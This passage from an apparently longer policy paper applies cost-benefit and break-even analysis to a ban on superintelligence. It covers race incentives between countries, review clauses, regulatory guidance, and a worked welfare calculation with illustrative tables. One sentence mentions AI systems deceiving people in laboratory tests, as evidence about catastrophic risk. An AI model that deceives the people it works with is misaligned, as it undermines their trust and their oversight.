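Between 10.5 and 63.2, a range the paper calls the "suicide region", each country deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. If the catastrophe would cause a loss of 2,000, the upper bound rises to 115.8, but the lower bound stays at 10.5 because both countries suffer the catastrophe whichever of them deploys.

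A country that thinks its own laboratories are safer than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If it puts the chance of safe deployment at 95% for itself and 93% for its rival, and a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, going first lowers the expected loss by 20. That is twice the cost of deployment, so the country would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing.

The calculation assumes that the rival will deploy if the country doesn't, so it compares leading only with following, not with a world in which neither country deploys. It also leaves valuing the option to wait to future research. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a choice between racing and pausing in which countries can regard catastrophe as worse than losing. Once the risk is high enough, pausing becomes a country's best response. In some cases both countries prefer a joint pause, but each needs to trust the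 other to keep it.

A rough calculation shows how likely a rival must be to build before a ban stops being worthwhile. In the two-period example with a D of 1,000, suppose the rival may build at once, with the same 5% risk, and would keep all the gain. Waiting is then worth 81.9 if the rival holds back and minus 50 if it builds. Assuming that building now would stop the rival, the country should wait only if the chance that the rival builds is below 28%.

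Governments can restore some of the value of waiting by changing these payoffs. With the same figures, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* implies that the winner would have to promise the loser about 45% of the prize to remove the incentive to deploy too early. Inspections would help while the rival is still far behind, because the leader could safely slow down. Near the end of the race, however, a country that sees its rival about to finish might rush to deploy an unsafe system. The paper also predicts that a smaller AI disaster would not stop the race, because the prize for winning would be just as large.

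### Review dates and exit conditions

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 tells American agencies to consider deferring a decision when more study could reduce the uncertainty. Under its guidance on "real options", the term for option value in investment decisions, an agency may count the benefit of delay as a cost of acting now if some costs are irreversible. It must also count the harm that delay does to health and safety. This advice suits ordinary rules, where regulating is the irreversible step because companies have to buy equipment. But a superintelligence ban is itself a way of waiting, so both its supporters and its opponents could cite this guidance.

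The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* notes that the 2023 draft of the circular would have reserved real options analysis for narrow cases, such as exhaustible resources and endangered species. The paper also quotes a warning that postponing a rule may be especially costly when the rule protects against irreversible harm. Britain's Green Book has long recommended real options analysis for uncertain decisions that a department can revisit. Treasury guidance on climate change gives the example of flood defenses that engineers can raise later.

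The method favors a ban that a government can end over one that it cannot. The next table compares several bans, using the two-period example and assuming that each five-year review has a 25% chance of showing whether superintelligence is safe.

| Policy | Value if D is 1,000 | Value if D is 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 45 | −55 |
| Ban for five years, then build whatever the evidence | 39 | −47 |
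| Ban that lapses after five years unless a review finds danger | 50 | −15 |
| Ban that becomes permanent after five years unless a review finds safety | 20 | 20 |
| Ban with a review every five years until one finds safety | 58 | 58 |
| Permanent ban | 0 | 0 |

A fixed delay with no review is worse than building now at the lower D and only slightly better at the higher D. A sunset clause, under which a law expires unless legislators renew it, resembles the option in the third row. It protects against entrenchment, but letting the ban lapse just because a review was inconclusive is dangerous if the loss would be very large.

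Repeated reviews do best at both values of D, but only if governments hold them. If one review in five never took place and the ban then became permanent, the value would fall from 58 to 34. At a D of 1,000, that is worse than building now. A law could lower this risk by setting the review dates, naming an independent body to carry them out and requiring a vote on its findings.

Bostrom's paper supports basing the decision on evidence rather than a date. In one version of his model, researchers test the system as they make it safer. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 to about 5 years and cuts the risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it brings the launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because the tests often show that further waiting is not worth it. Expected welfare rises by about 3% or more in both scenarios.

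The Statement on Superintelligence also sets conditions for lifting its proposed ban, but it does not specify which test results should count as evidence of safety. If researchers could produce that evidence only by studying a system the law forbids them to build, the ban would be permanent in practice, and an assessor should value it as such.

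## When costs can be measured and benefits cannot

An agency assessing a superintelligence ban could estimate some of the ban's effects from company accounts within a few months. It could only guess at others, including the two largest, which are forgone explosive growth and averted catastrophe. Whether the ban passes a cost-benefit test may depend on how the agency treats those guesses.

### What an analyst can count

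The measurable costs are compliance, cancelled investment and lost sales. Compliance means paying for inspections, reports and lawyers, as under any licensing law. Cancelled investment and lost sales appear in companies' spending plans and order books, but analysts can easily overstate them.

Suppose a company has spent $4 billion of a planned $10 billion on a data center when the ban stops work, and it can sell the site and chips for $2.5 billion. The country loses $1.5 billion, plus whatever the project would have earned above an ordinary return. It does not lose the unspent $6 billion, which the company can invest elsewhere. A chipmaker that loses a $100 million order is out less than $100 million, because it saves the cost of making the chips. An analyst who adds the fall in a company's share price to its lost profits counts the same loss twice, because the price already reflects expected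 profits.

Non-catastrophic AI accidents are partly measurable. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects them to become a normal part of the economy because companies are adding unpredictable systems to already complex networks. He argues that a country should judge AI by its benefits minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. By that reasoning, an analyst should subtract those costs from the forgone gain.

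Explosive growth and catastrophe are both speculative, and they count on opposite sides of a cost-benefit analysis. Leaving one out can therefore bias the result in either direction. In the next table, a hypothetical ban has measured costs of $0.3 trillion a year, forgoes growth worth $4 trillion and averts catastrophic losses of $5 trillion.

| What the analyst includes | Net benefit of the ban, trillions of dollars a year |
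|---|---|
| Measured costs only | −0.3 |
| Measured costs and forgone growth | −4.3 |
| Measured costs and averted catastrophe | +4.7 |
| Everything | +0.7 |

If the averted catastrophe were worth only $3 trillion, the ban's full net benefit would be −$1.3 trillion, but an analyst who left out lost growth would wrongly report +$2.7 trillion. Critics of cost-benefit analysis, such as Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling in *Priceless* (2004), complain that officials treat benefits without a price as worthless. The complaint is fair for many pollution rules, whose costs are mostly known, but the largest cost of a superintelligence ban, lost growth, has no reliable price either.

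The analyst should apply the same standard of evidence to AI's possible harms and gains. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers use modeling, simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons as well as observed harms. A department that followed this advice could include estimates of catastrophe, but it would also have to include economists' growth models. If it accepted only observed effects, it would have to exclude both.

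An analyst can hold the growth benefit and the extinction risk to the same standard and still give them different weights. Growth models use real data on past automation, but none from an economy growing at 30% a year. AI systems have deceived people in laboratory tests, though no test has shown one capable of killing everyone. For either outcome, the analyst can ask what would happen, by what steps, where the probability comes from and what evidence would change it.

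### What the official guidance requires

The reinstated 2003 version of Circular A-4 tells agencies to carry out a "threshold" or break-even analysis when effects they cannot quantify are likely to be important. The agency asks how small the unquantified benefits could be, or how large the unquantified costs would have to be, for the rule's net benefits to equal zero. An agency that could not estimate forgone growth would therefore have to ask how much of it would reduce the ban's net benefits to zero.

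For most rules, an agency may describe its uncertainty in words or vary one input at a time. Rules with economic effects above $1 billion a year require a formal analysis, in which the agency should assign probability distributions to its main inputs and calculate a range of results. Center for Effective Government's *OMB Finalizes Changes to Regulatory Decision-Making* criticized the $1 billion threshold as seemingly arbitrary because OIRA had not explained it. The exact threshold hardly matters for a ban that costs hundreds of billions of dollars.

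The circular lets agencies get probabilities from simulations or from the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers in between. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* describes a Delphi study of 24 American experts in early 2025. They assessed 11 kinds of legal and policy measures, were not optimistic about most of them, and became more skeptical over the three rounds. But they were judging whether the measures were feasible and desirable, so an agency could not use their answers as estimates of how much risk a ban would remove.

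If the science is too uncertain to estimate probabilities, the circular allows an agency to present separate scenarios without saying how likely each is. An agency could use this option to avoid publishing a probability of extinction, but then it could not calculate an expected net benefit.

British departments calculate switching values, the levels that inputs would have to reach for officials to recommend a different option. They also correct for optimism bias, the tendency of people who propose a project to underestimate its cost and overestimate its benefits. The Treasury's older guidance suggested raising estimates of the capital cost of equipment and development projects by 10% to 200%, based on how far past projects had overrun.

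The correction for optimism is hard to apply to a ban. An official who followed the guidance mechanically would raise the estimate of the ban's compliance costs and lower the estimate of its safety benefits. But the forecast of an AI boom may also be optimistic, and this assessment includes the boom in business as usual, where officials rarely check for optimism. The official should lower the boom's forecast gains too, even though nobody has a record of similar booms from which to calculate the reduction.

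In its June 2026 progress report on the Green Book, HM Treasury gives "significant unmonetisable benefits" as a reason to accept a benefit-cost ratio below one. It also expects proposals with low ratios to be rigorously scrutinised, and it expects new summary tables to show ministers the full range of effects. When the report was published, the Treasury had not yet issued its further guidance on transformational change or said how much detail departments should provide for proposals of different sizes.

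### Breaking even at 1% of GDP

Suppose a ban's measured costs come to 1% of American GDP a year. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) puts that at more than $310 billion, which is about $900 per resident. At a VSL of $10 million, which values all American lives at $3.4 quadrillion, the ban breaks even if it cuts the yearly risk of extinction by

$310 billion / $3.4 quadrillion = 0.0091 percentage points,

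or about 1 in 11,000. This matches the rule of thumb in Jones, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person.

The concerned experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. Spread evenly, that is about 0.3% a year, and the ban would have to remove 3% of it to break even. The skeptics' forecast of 0.12%, spread the same way, is 0.0016% a year, so even a ban that removed all of it would save less than a fifth of what it cost. But if the skeptics thought the whole danger fell within the ban's ten years, a ban that removed 76% of it would break even.

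In Britain, 1% of output is roughly £30 billion a year. At the lower British value of £2 million per prevented death, the required cut in risk is about 1 in 4,600, more than twice the American figure.

The figure of 1 in 11,000 holds only if the ban removes the risk permanently. If the ban only delays the danger from the 2030s to the 2040s, it gives each person ten more years of life instead of the roughly 40 on which the VSL is based. The required reduction in risk is then about four times as large, or 1 in 2,700.

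If a milder rule is available, breaking even against business as usual is also too easy a test for a ban. Suppose a licensing law would cost 0.3% of GDP a year and cut the yearly risk by 1 in 10,000. The ban would cost 0.7% of GDP a year more than licensing, so it is the better choice only if it cuts the yearly risk by at least 1 in 6,100, which is its switching value against licensing.

Forgone growth changes the break-even figure much more. The next table assumes a ten-year ban that holds growth at 2% and has measured costs of 1% of GDP a year. Without the ban, faster growth would start at once. The table includes only output lost during the ten years, without discounting. The VSL remains $10 million. The last column converts lost output into welfare at a μ of 1.25, assuming that consumption rises in line with output.

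| Growth without the ban | Average yearly cost, share of today's GDP | Break-even cut in yearly extinction risk | Break-even cut using welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (measured costs only) | 1% | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 2.2% | 2.2% | 1 in 4,900 | 1 in 5,400 |
| 4% | 14% | 1 in 770 | 1 in 980 |
| 10% | 65% | 1 in 170 | 1 in 280 |
| 30% | 443% | 1 in 25 | 1 in 100 |

With the invented probabilities used earlier for these four growth rates (55%, 30%, 10% and 5%), the ban must cut the yearly risk by 1 in 320 to break even in dollars, or by 1 in 800 to break even in welfare. These cuts are 14 to 34 times as large as the 1 in 11,000 required when forgone growth is left out. An agency that published only the 1-in-11,000 figure would be using break-even analysis for the speculative benefit while setting the speculative cost to zero.

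### Lessons from homeland security

American officials have used break-even analysis most heavily for rules against terrorism. *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations* notes that agencies had mostly not done cost-benefit analysis for such rules, though they did it routinely for transport, safety and the environment. Officials said this was partly because they did not understand the probabilities well. The Department of Homeland Security therefore calculated how many attacks a rule would have to prevent to justify its cost.

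In 2007, researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, tried to improve on this for a proposal that would require people to show specified documents when entering the United States by land. They used a model built for insurers to estimate the expected yearly loss from terrorism at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion. The rule would break even if it reduced that loss by 7% to 13%. If the actual expected loss were half as large, the rule would have to reduce it by twice the percentage to break even.

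Readers could judge whether a 7% reduction was plausible because they had a separate estimate of the danger. They cannot do this with a break-even figure alone. For example, an agency may report that a rule is justified if it prevents one large attack every ten years, without saying whether such attacks would otherwise happen that often or whether terrorists would choose another target.

In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart applied the method to homeland security as a whole. They estimated that annual domestic spending had risen by $75 billion since the attacks of September 11, 2001, a figure they consider very conservative, and assumed that the extra spending removed 45% of the risk. For attacks that would each cause $100 million of damage, like the failed Times Square car bomb of 2010, the spending would break even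 only if about 1,667 attacks a year would otherwise succeed, or more than four a day. For attacks that would each cause $200 billion of damage, the break-even number is slightly under one a year.

The choice of attack changes the answer by a factor of 2,000, so an agency can make almost any program look worthwhile by choosing a large enough disaster. Mueller and Stewart, in an abstract quoted in Schneier's *Counterterrorism Security Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2011), accuse officials of "probability neglect", which includes dwelling on worst cases and adding probabilities that they should multiply. An analyst could easily make the second mistake with AI. If a catastrophe requires three independent failures, each with a 20% chance, multiplying gives the correct probability of 0.8%, but adding gives 60%.

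*Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* objects that officials overlook costs. Among these it includes 2,300 lives lost by the end of 2003 because fear of flying and extra screening led people to drive instead. A superintelligence ban could also cause deaths indirectly, for example by delaying a medical discovery.

Mueller and Stewart's criticism does not fully apply to superintelligence. They argue that officials can measure the risk of terrorism because there are decades of data on how often terrorists attack and how much damage they do. Superintelligence has no such record, so an analyst cannot show that a required cut in risk is as absurd as four car bombs a day.

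In October 2025, RAND published a similar analysis for AI, *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, by Brian Jackson and David Frelinger. According to a summary in RAND's *September 11 2001 Terrorist Attacks* collection, they examine "what must be true" for the benefits of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to justify the costs. They drew on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters. Jackson later said the resulting AI scenarios would cost from millions of dollars to billions or more, well short of a national catastrophe.

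Preventing accidents the size of the July 2024 CrowdStrike failure cannot justify a superintelligence ban. The insurer Parametrix estimated that CrowdStrike's faulty software update cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion. A ban costing $310 billion a year would have to prevent about 57 such failures a year to break even, more than one a week, and narrower AI, which would stay legal, might cause many of them anyway. The case for a ban therefore depends on preventing catastrophes, where the evidence is weakest. Cheaper precautions, such as backup systems, can break even by preventing ordinary accidents alone.

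### What governments counted for earlier AI rules

In its 2021 impact assessment for the proposed AI Act, the European Commission estimated that the supplier of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000 would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance and €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. Users would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The Commission put total compliance costs at €100 million to €500 million by 2025. It described the benefits, such as greater safety, better protection of rights and more public trust, but did not give them a monetary value.

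Even the measurable costs were disputed. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Commission's 2021 proposal, estimated that it would cost €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's supporting study replied that the think tank had applied the highest costs far too widely. The rules closest to a superintelligence ban, those for general-purpose AI models, were not in the 2021 proposal. Legislators added them during the negotiations, and the Commission did not publish a new impact assessment.

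EU law does not require a measure's benefits to exceed its costs. RAND's *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* explains that a measure must be suitable for a legitimate aim, be the least restrictive of the equally effective options, and impose a burden that does not "clearly outweigh" its benefit. The word "clearly" gives regulators some room when they cannot measure the benefit. But the least-restrictive requirement would make a ban hard to defend if licensing worked equally well.

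California's privacy agency assessed its rules on automated decisions together with rules on cybersecurity audits and privacy risk assessments. In 2024 it expected about 52,000 businesses to spend a total of $3.5 billion on compliance in the first year. After narrowing the rules in 2025, it cut that estimate to $1.2 billion. The original assessment valued the reduction in cybercrime from the security rules at $1.5 billion in the first year, rising to $66.3 billion in the tenth. The agency did not estimate a dollar value for the main benefits of the automated-decision rules, such as less discrimination in hiring and lending. A reader who looked only at the package's total would therefore overestimate how much it supports the automated-decision rules.

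The US Commerce Department's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, published in January 2025, restricted exports of advanced chips to most of the world. It gave many countries a quota equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027. At roughly $30,000 a chip, each quota was worth about $1.5 billion, so lost sales should have been among the easier effects to estimate. Yet the rule appears to give no dollar figure for lost sales or for the added security. Its burden estimates cover paperwork, including about half an hour to file a license application. In May 2025, before most of the requirements took effect, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

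None of these governments valued a reduction in catastrophic risk or counted forgone transformative growth. An agency assessing a ban could cite them as precedents for omitting both, but their rules allowed AI development to continue, so the omissions mattered less than they would in an assessment of a ban.

### When an agency counts only the costs

President Trump's 2025 deregulation order caps regulatory costs. For fiscal 2025, it required the total cost of new rules, minus savings from repeals, to be well below zero. For later years, OMB gives each agency a limit. The calculation leaves out benefits, so a rule that costs $1 billion uses up $1 billion of the agency's limit whether it saves $20 billion worth of lives or none.

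The 1993 order still requires agencies to weigh benefits, so the cap adds to cost-benefit analysis rather than replacing it. A civilian agency that issued a superintelligence ban without a national security exemption would need to find $310 billion a year of savings from other rules. OMB measures cost as what society gives up, so if the agency also put the expected forgone growth into dollars, using the probabilities above, it would need another $10 trillion a year. The agency would therefore have a strong reason to leave that growth unquantified. A later administration that repealed the ban could claim the full savings and deduct nothing for the higher risk of extinction.

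In January 2026, the *New York Times* reported that the EPA would stop putting a dollar value on lives saved by reducing fine particles and ozone. The agency's analysis of its new standards for gas turbines confirms the change. The EPA said its earlier estimates had given the public "false precision", and that it would continue to quantify emissions but not put a dollar value on these health effects until it had more confidence in the modeling. Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, said the agency still considers lives saved. The change applies only to these two pollutants, but the agency still puts a dollar value on companies' costs.

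In 2024, the EPA estimated that a stricter limit on fine particles would bring health benefits of up to $46 billion in 2032 at a cost of about $0.6 billion. If the health benefits are given no dollar value, the same rule has a net cost of about $0.6 billion. The agency had decades of health studies to support its estimate. If the uncertainty in those studies is a reason to leave out a benefit, the greater uncertainty about AI is a much stronger reason to leave out both the benefit of averting an AI catastrophe and the cost of forgoing an AI boom.

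### Deciding without probabilities

Some scholars think a government should stop calculating expected values when it cannot assign probabilities. The table applies their proposals to the invented figures from the two-period example, where safe superintelligence is worth 100 and a catastrophe costs 1,000.

| Policy | System is safe | System is dangerous, rivals hold back | System is dangerous, a rival builds it |
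|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Ban with a review every five years | 61 | 0 | 0 − 1,000 |
| Permanent ban | 0 | 0 | 0 − 1,000 |

Under maximin, the government chooses the policy with the best worst case. If the analyst leaves out the last column, maximin favors a ban but ranks a ban with reviews equal to a permanent one, although the reviews are worth 61 if the system is safe. If the analyst includes the last column, every policy has the same worst case, so maximin cannot rank them. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that following maximin would make ordinary life impossible. For example, someone in New York with a dull job would have to refuse a much better one in Chicago because the plane might crash on the way.

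The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower form of maximin, limited by conditions he takes from John Rawls. He argues that people should follow it only if they have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. He adds that the outcomes must be realistic. The condition about gains is the hardest for a ban to satisfy. A wealthy person with a high μ might care little about becoming ten times as rich, but someone dying of a disease would care a great deal about the chance that superintelligence could cure it.

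Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran OIRA under President Obama, has proposed a precautionary principle for catastrophic harms. When regulators cannot assign probabilities to the worst outcomes, he would let them pay to eliminate the worst one, provided that the cost is not extreme. He rejects stronger versions, under which any possible harm justifies regulation, because regulation also creates possible harms and a government that applied such a version consistently would have no permissible option.

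In his 2020 article "Maximin", Sunstein also warns against precautions that eliminate the chance of "miracles", meaning extraordinarily large gains of low or unknown probability. He calls them a mirror image of worst cases. This accurately describes the dilemma over superintelligence, so his principle does not clearly support a ban. The principle works best for precautions that are cheap compared with the danger. To know whether a ban is cheap, a regulator would have to estimate forgone growth, one of the numbers the principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

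In 2003, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out a method called robust decision-making. Analysts simulate each policy in thousands of possible futures, without saying how likely each future is. They look for the conditions under which a policy fails, revise the policy and run it again. They want a policy that does acceptably well in as many futures as possible. Water managers have used the method to plan for shortages on the Colorado River.

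Analysts often score policies by regret, the gap between a policy's result and the best result available in the same future. In the table, the largest regret is 1,000 for building now, 100 for a permanent ban and 39 for a ban with reviews, so the ban with reviews looks robust. But suppose we add a future in which a pandemic worth −1,000 arrives before the first review, and only superintelligence could have stopped it. The largest regret rises to 1,100 for both bans but stays at 1,000 for building now, which becomes the lowest of the three.

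Adding one column reverses the recommendation, even if almost nobody considers the future it represents likely. Excluding that future as too improbable would itself be a judgment about probability. Supporters of the method reply that it is meant to show which conditions make each policy fail, leaving officials to judge how plausible those conditions are. An official using it to evaluate a ban would still have to decide whether a pandemic that only superintelligence could stop is more plausible than a superintelligence that kills everyone.

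## A worked assessment of a ten-year ban

Suppose a laboratory is ready to launch superintelligence tomorrow, and governments can either allow the launch or ban superintelligence everywhere for ten years. The calculation below puts a value on each choice. Its inputs are illustrative round numbers, and readers can replace any of them and redo the sums by hand. The calculation is a small version of the explicit welfare analysis that Freeman and Groom's review for HM Treasury recommended for the largest projects.

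### The two choices

Everyone alive has 40 years left. A year of life at today's income is worth ν years of consumption, with ν set at 6. The launch kills everyone with probability p. Otherwise it multiplies everyone's consumption by N at once, which adds G to the welfare of each later year. The utility function introduced earlier gives G for any N and μ. Without a ban, a person's expected welfare is

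(1 − p) × 40(ν + G).

With a ban, the person lives ten years at today's income and then faces a launch whose risk is lower by Δp:

10ν + (1 − p + Δp) × 30(ν + G).

The ban breaks even when the two are equal, which happens at

Δp = ⅓ × [(1 − p) − ν/(ν + G)].

The ⅓ is the ten years of delay divided by the 30 years of life that remain after it.

In the central case, p is 10%, N is 10 and μ is 1.25, so G is 1.75. Launching now is worth 279.0 years of today's consumption per person. A ban that leaves the risk unchanged is worth 269.3. Each percentage point of risk that the ban removes adds 2.3, so the ban must remove 4.2 points to be worth as much as launching now.

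Nine years of 30% growth would bring roughly a tenfold rise. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) cites Tom Davidson's tentative estimate of a 30% chance of at least ten such years before 2100.

Jones derived the ratio ν = 6 from a $10 million VSL and consumption of $40,000. In his later paper on safety spending, he keeps the $10 million VSL but uses consumption of $56,000, which implies a ν of about 4.5. With that value, the ban must remove 6.0 points instead of 4.2.

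Another check is the income at which, under the utility function, life is no better than death. With ν = 6, that income is about $1,000 a year at μ = 1.25, which is at least arguable, and about $5,700 at μ = 2. Billions of people live on less than $5,700 a year and plainly want to go on living, so the μ = 2 results deserve less trust for the world's poor than for Americans.

### How much risk the ban must remove

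The next table gives the break-even cut in percentage points when the risk is 10%. "None" means the ban passes even if it makes the launch no safer.

| Consumption after launch (today = 1) | Gains added up in money | μ = 1 | μ = 1.25 | μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | none | none | none | none |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.1 | none | none |
| 10 | 16.7 | 5.9 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 28.1 | 11.1 | 7.1 | 1.4 |
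| Infinite | 30.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 1.4 |

Any required cut above 10 points exceeds the whole risk, so the ban fails however well it works. An analyst who counts a tenfold gain in money without allowing for diminishing value would therefore reject every ten-year ban. That analyst would also be inconsistent because, as Jones points out, if extra money never lost value, a year of life would be worth only one year's consumption. With ν at 1, the required cut is 26.7 points.

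At μ = 2, welfare has a ceiling, so moving from a tenfold gain to an infinite one raises the cut in risk needed to justify the ban by less than half a point. At μ = 1, a hundredfold gain is enough to make the ban fail the cost-benefit test even if it removes all of the risk.

Separating the costs and benefits explains the row for a 10% gain. In the central case, the ban forgoes a 90% chance of ten years of higher consumption, a cost of 0.9 × 10 × 1.75, or 15.8 years of today's consumption. But it also guarantees ten years of life that an immediate launch would have put at risk, a benefit of 0.1 × 10 × 6, or 6.0. If consumption would rise by only 10%, the cost falls to 0.8 and the benefit stays at 6.0.

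Delay alone therefore pays whenever pν is greater than (1 − p)G, or

p > G/(ν + G).

At μ = 1.25, the threshold is 1.5% for a 10% gain and 23% for a tenfold gain. If the risk is above the threshold, launching in any year does more expected harm than good, and each year of delay helps. A permanent ban would then be better than a ten-year ban that leaves the risk unchanged.

Extreme danger and extreme gains probably come together, so a technology that can kill everyone is unlikely to make people only 10% richer. If the weaker system carried a 1% risk, the ban would again have to reduce that risk, but only by 0.2 percentage points.

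The ban also has a lower threshold. If p is below a quarter of G/(ν + G), which is 5.6% in the central case, even a ban that removes all the risk fails. The table applies the central case to the estimates reported earlier, although those forecasts cover longer periods than a single launch.

| Source of the estimate | Risk | Break-even cut, points | Share of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical forecasters | 0.12% | 7.5 | impossible |
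| AI researchers, median | 5% | 5.9 | impossible |
| AI researchers, mean | 16.2% | 2.1 | 13% |
| Concerned experts | 20% | 0.9 | 4% |

The required cut in risk shrinks as the risk grows, because an immediate launch is worth less and the ten safe years are worth more. On these assumptions, someone who accepts the researchers' median estimate should narrowly oppose the ban, while someone who accepts their mean should support it if it removes at least about an eighth of the risk.

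### A ban by one country

Now let one country adopt the ban alone. A share λ of the risk comes from foreign laboratories, which launch at the start and take no notice of the ban. Suppose that the ban removes all of the domestic risk. It is then worth

(1 − λp) × [10ν + 30(ν + G)].

In the central case, the bracket is 292.5, and the ban is better than launching now, which scores 279.0, only if λ is below about 46%. This limit is 33% at μ = 1 and 70% at μ = 2. For a hundredfold gain, the limit falls to 24% at μ = 1.25, and at μ = 1 the ban is worse than launching now even if no risk comes from abroad.

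In the hypothetical race described earlier between American and foreign laboratories, the foreign ones contributed 5.2 percentage points of the 10% total risk, so λ was 52%. An American ban would fail the cost-benefit test by only 1.7 years of consumption per person. It would fail by much more if stopping the American laboratories made foreign ones more likely to finish first.

The assumption that all of the domestic risk would be removed is also generous. If ten years of safety work removed half of it, the ban would pass the cost-benefit test only if λ were below 11%. Britain has few of the leading laboratories, so it could hardly meet either condition unless its ban changed what other countries do.

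### What the calculation leaves out

Each row of the next table changes one thing in the worldwide version, where the central break-even cut is 4.2 points.

| Change | New break-even cut, points | Effect on the case for a ban |
|---|---|---|
| One future generation also counts | 1.1 | stronger |
| Superintelligence would have arrived in year five anyway | 2.1 | stronger |
| Narrower AI makes people 35% richer during the ban | 3.0 | stronger |
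| A 1% chance of another catastrophe that superintelligence would have prevented | 5.4 | weaker |
| Welfare discounted at 1.5% a year | 5.6 | weaker |
| Survivors of the launch live 20 years longer | 5.6 | weaker |
| Development restarts with two points of extra risk | 6.2 | weaker |

The row for a future generation follows Jones, who treats a newborn's life as worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. Adding one future generation as large as today's population therefore triples the loss from extinction, from 40 years of life per living person to 120. The loss from delay is still only ten years of gains.

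Longer lives make a successful launch more valuable, but they also make extinction a greater loss. If everyone lived through the ban, the extra 20 years would lower the required cut to 2.5 points. At the present death rate, however, about 8% of people would die during the ban and miss the extra years, which raises the required cut to 5.6 points. With the 1,400 years of remaining life that Bostrom imagines, it would be 7.7 points.

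Discounting weakens the case for the ban here because the cost comes in the first decade and most of the benefit comes later. But discounting doesn't always count against delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* finds that it favors waiting when the gain is a longer life of the same quality, and an early launch when the gain is a much better life.

The basic calculation holds income during the ban at today's level, and this assumption affects the result. Houlden added growth without advanced AI to Jones's model and found that such growth weakens the case for accepting high risks. Imports would have a similar effect under a national ban. Raising consumption 2.7-fold provides half the welfare gain of raising it tenfold. If residents could gain that much by buying foreign AI services, the limit on λ would rise from 46% to 74%. If the law let them import the whole gain, a ban that ended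 the domestic risk would pass at any λ below 100%.

The ban is meant to make the restart safer, and Δp already measures that effect. But the restart could instead be more dangerous. Bostrom lists several ways this could happen, including a national security exemption that moves the work into military programs with less oversight and perhaps less competent safety research. If such changes added two points of risk, researchers would have to remove 6.2 points to achieve a net cut of 4.2.

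### Which inputs matter most

If the worldwide ban removes half of the 10% risk, its benefits are worth 17.6 years of consumption per person and its costs 15.8, for a net value of 1.9 (the figures don't subtract exactly because of rounding). The next table ranks the inputs by how much this net value changes when each is varied alone.

| Input | Range | Net value of the ban across the range |
|---|---|---|
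| Risk at launch (p) | 0.12% to 20% | −17.3 to +21.3 |
| People who count | the living only, or one future generation as well | +1.9 to +32.9 |
| Share of the risk that the ban removes | 0% to 100% | −9.8 to +13.5 |
| Share of the risk from abroad (λ) | 0% to 100% | +1.9 to −15.8 |
| Rise in consumption (N) | twofold to hundredfold | +10.2 to −5.5 |
| Value of a year of life (ν) | 3 to 9 | −5.6 to +9.4 |
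| Elasticity of marginal utility (μ) | 1 to 2 | −2.3 to +8.3 |
| Extra years of life after launch | 0 to 20 | +1.9 to −2.2 |
| Discount rate for welfare (δ) | 0% to 1.5% | +1.9 to −1.0 |

The order depends on the ranges, which differ in width. The range for ν matches the values of a life that Jones uses in his simulations, $5 million to $15 million. The range for p comes from a disagreement between two groups of forecasters, either of which may be wrong. Extra years of life would move to the top if their range ran to 1,400 years of remaining life. The net value would then be −272 for a ban that removes half the risk and +224 for one that removes all of it.

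Even so, some of the ranking is fairly robust. The discount rate matters least. The growth forecast matters less than the danger, because diminishing marginal utility reduces a fiftyfold range in consumption to a fourfold range in G. If the analyst mistakenly adds up the gains in money instead of utility, the net value falls from +1.9 to −52.5, a larger change than any input in the table produces.

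Every input except the counting of future people can also change the sign of the answer. Ordinary appraisals are usually less sensitive to their inputs. In HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), an imaginary public service project has a net value of £582,000. Raising its equipment costs by 40% lowers that to £432,000, and the project still passes.

### The official summary table

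The same Treasury document shows how officials should set out their results for ministers. Its example is a table comparing five ways of reducing coastal pollution, including a ban on the pollutant. For each option, the table gives the measured social value, the effects that have no price, the cost to public finances, and who gains and loses. A superintelligence ban might appear as follows, with values in years of today's consumption per person. The ranges come from varying p between 0.12% and 20%.

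| Option | Net social value compared with business as usual | Effects without a price | Public finances | Who gains and loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual: launch now | 0 | 10% chance that human history ends | Higher tax revenue if the launch succeeds | Owners of AI companies may receive most of the gain |
| Worldwide ten-year ban that halves the risk | +1.9 (−17.3 to +21.3) | Future generations; less freedom of research; the ban may become permanent | Inspections; delayed tax revenue | Favors the young; costs the old and the seriously ill |
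| National ten-year ban that halves domestic risk, with λ at 50% | −6.7 (−17.4 to +4.8) | Less influence over foreign developers | As above, plus lost tax from AI companies | Domestic AI workers and investors lose |
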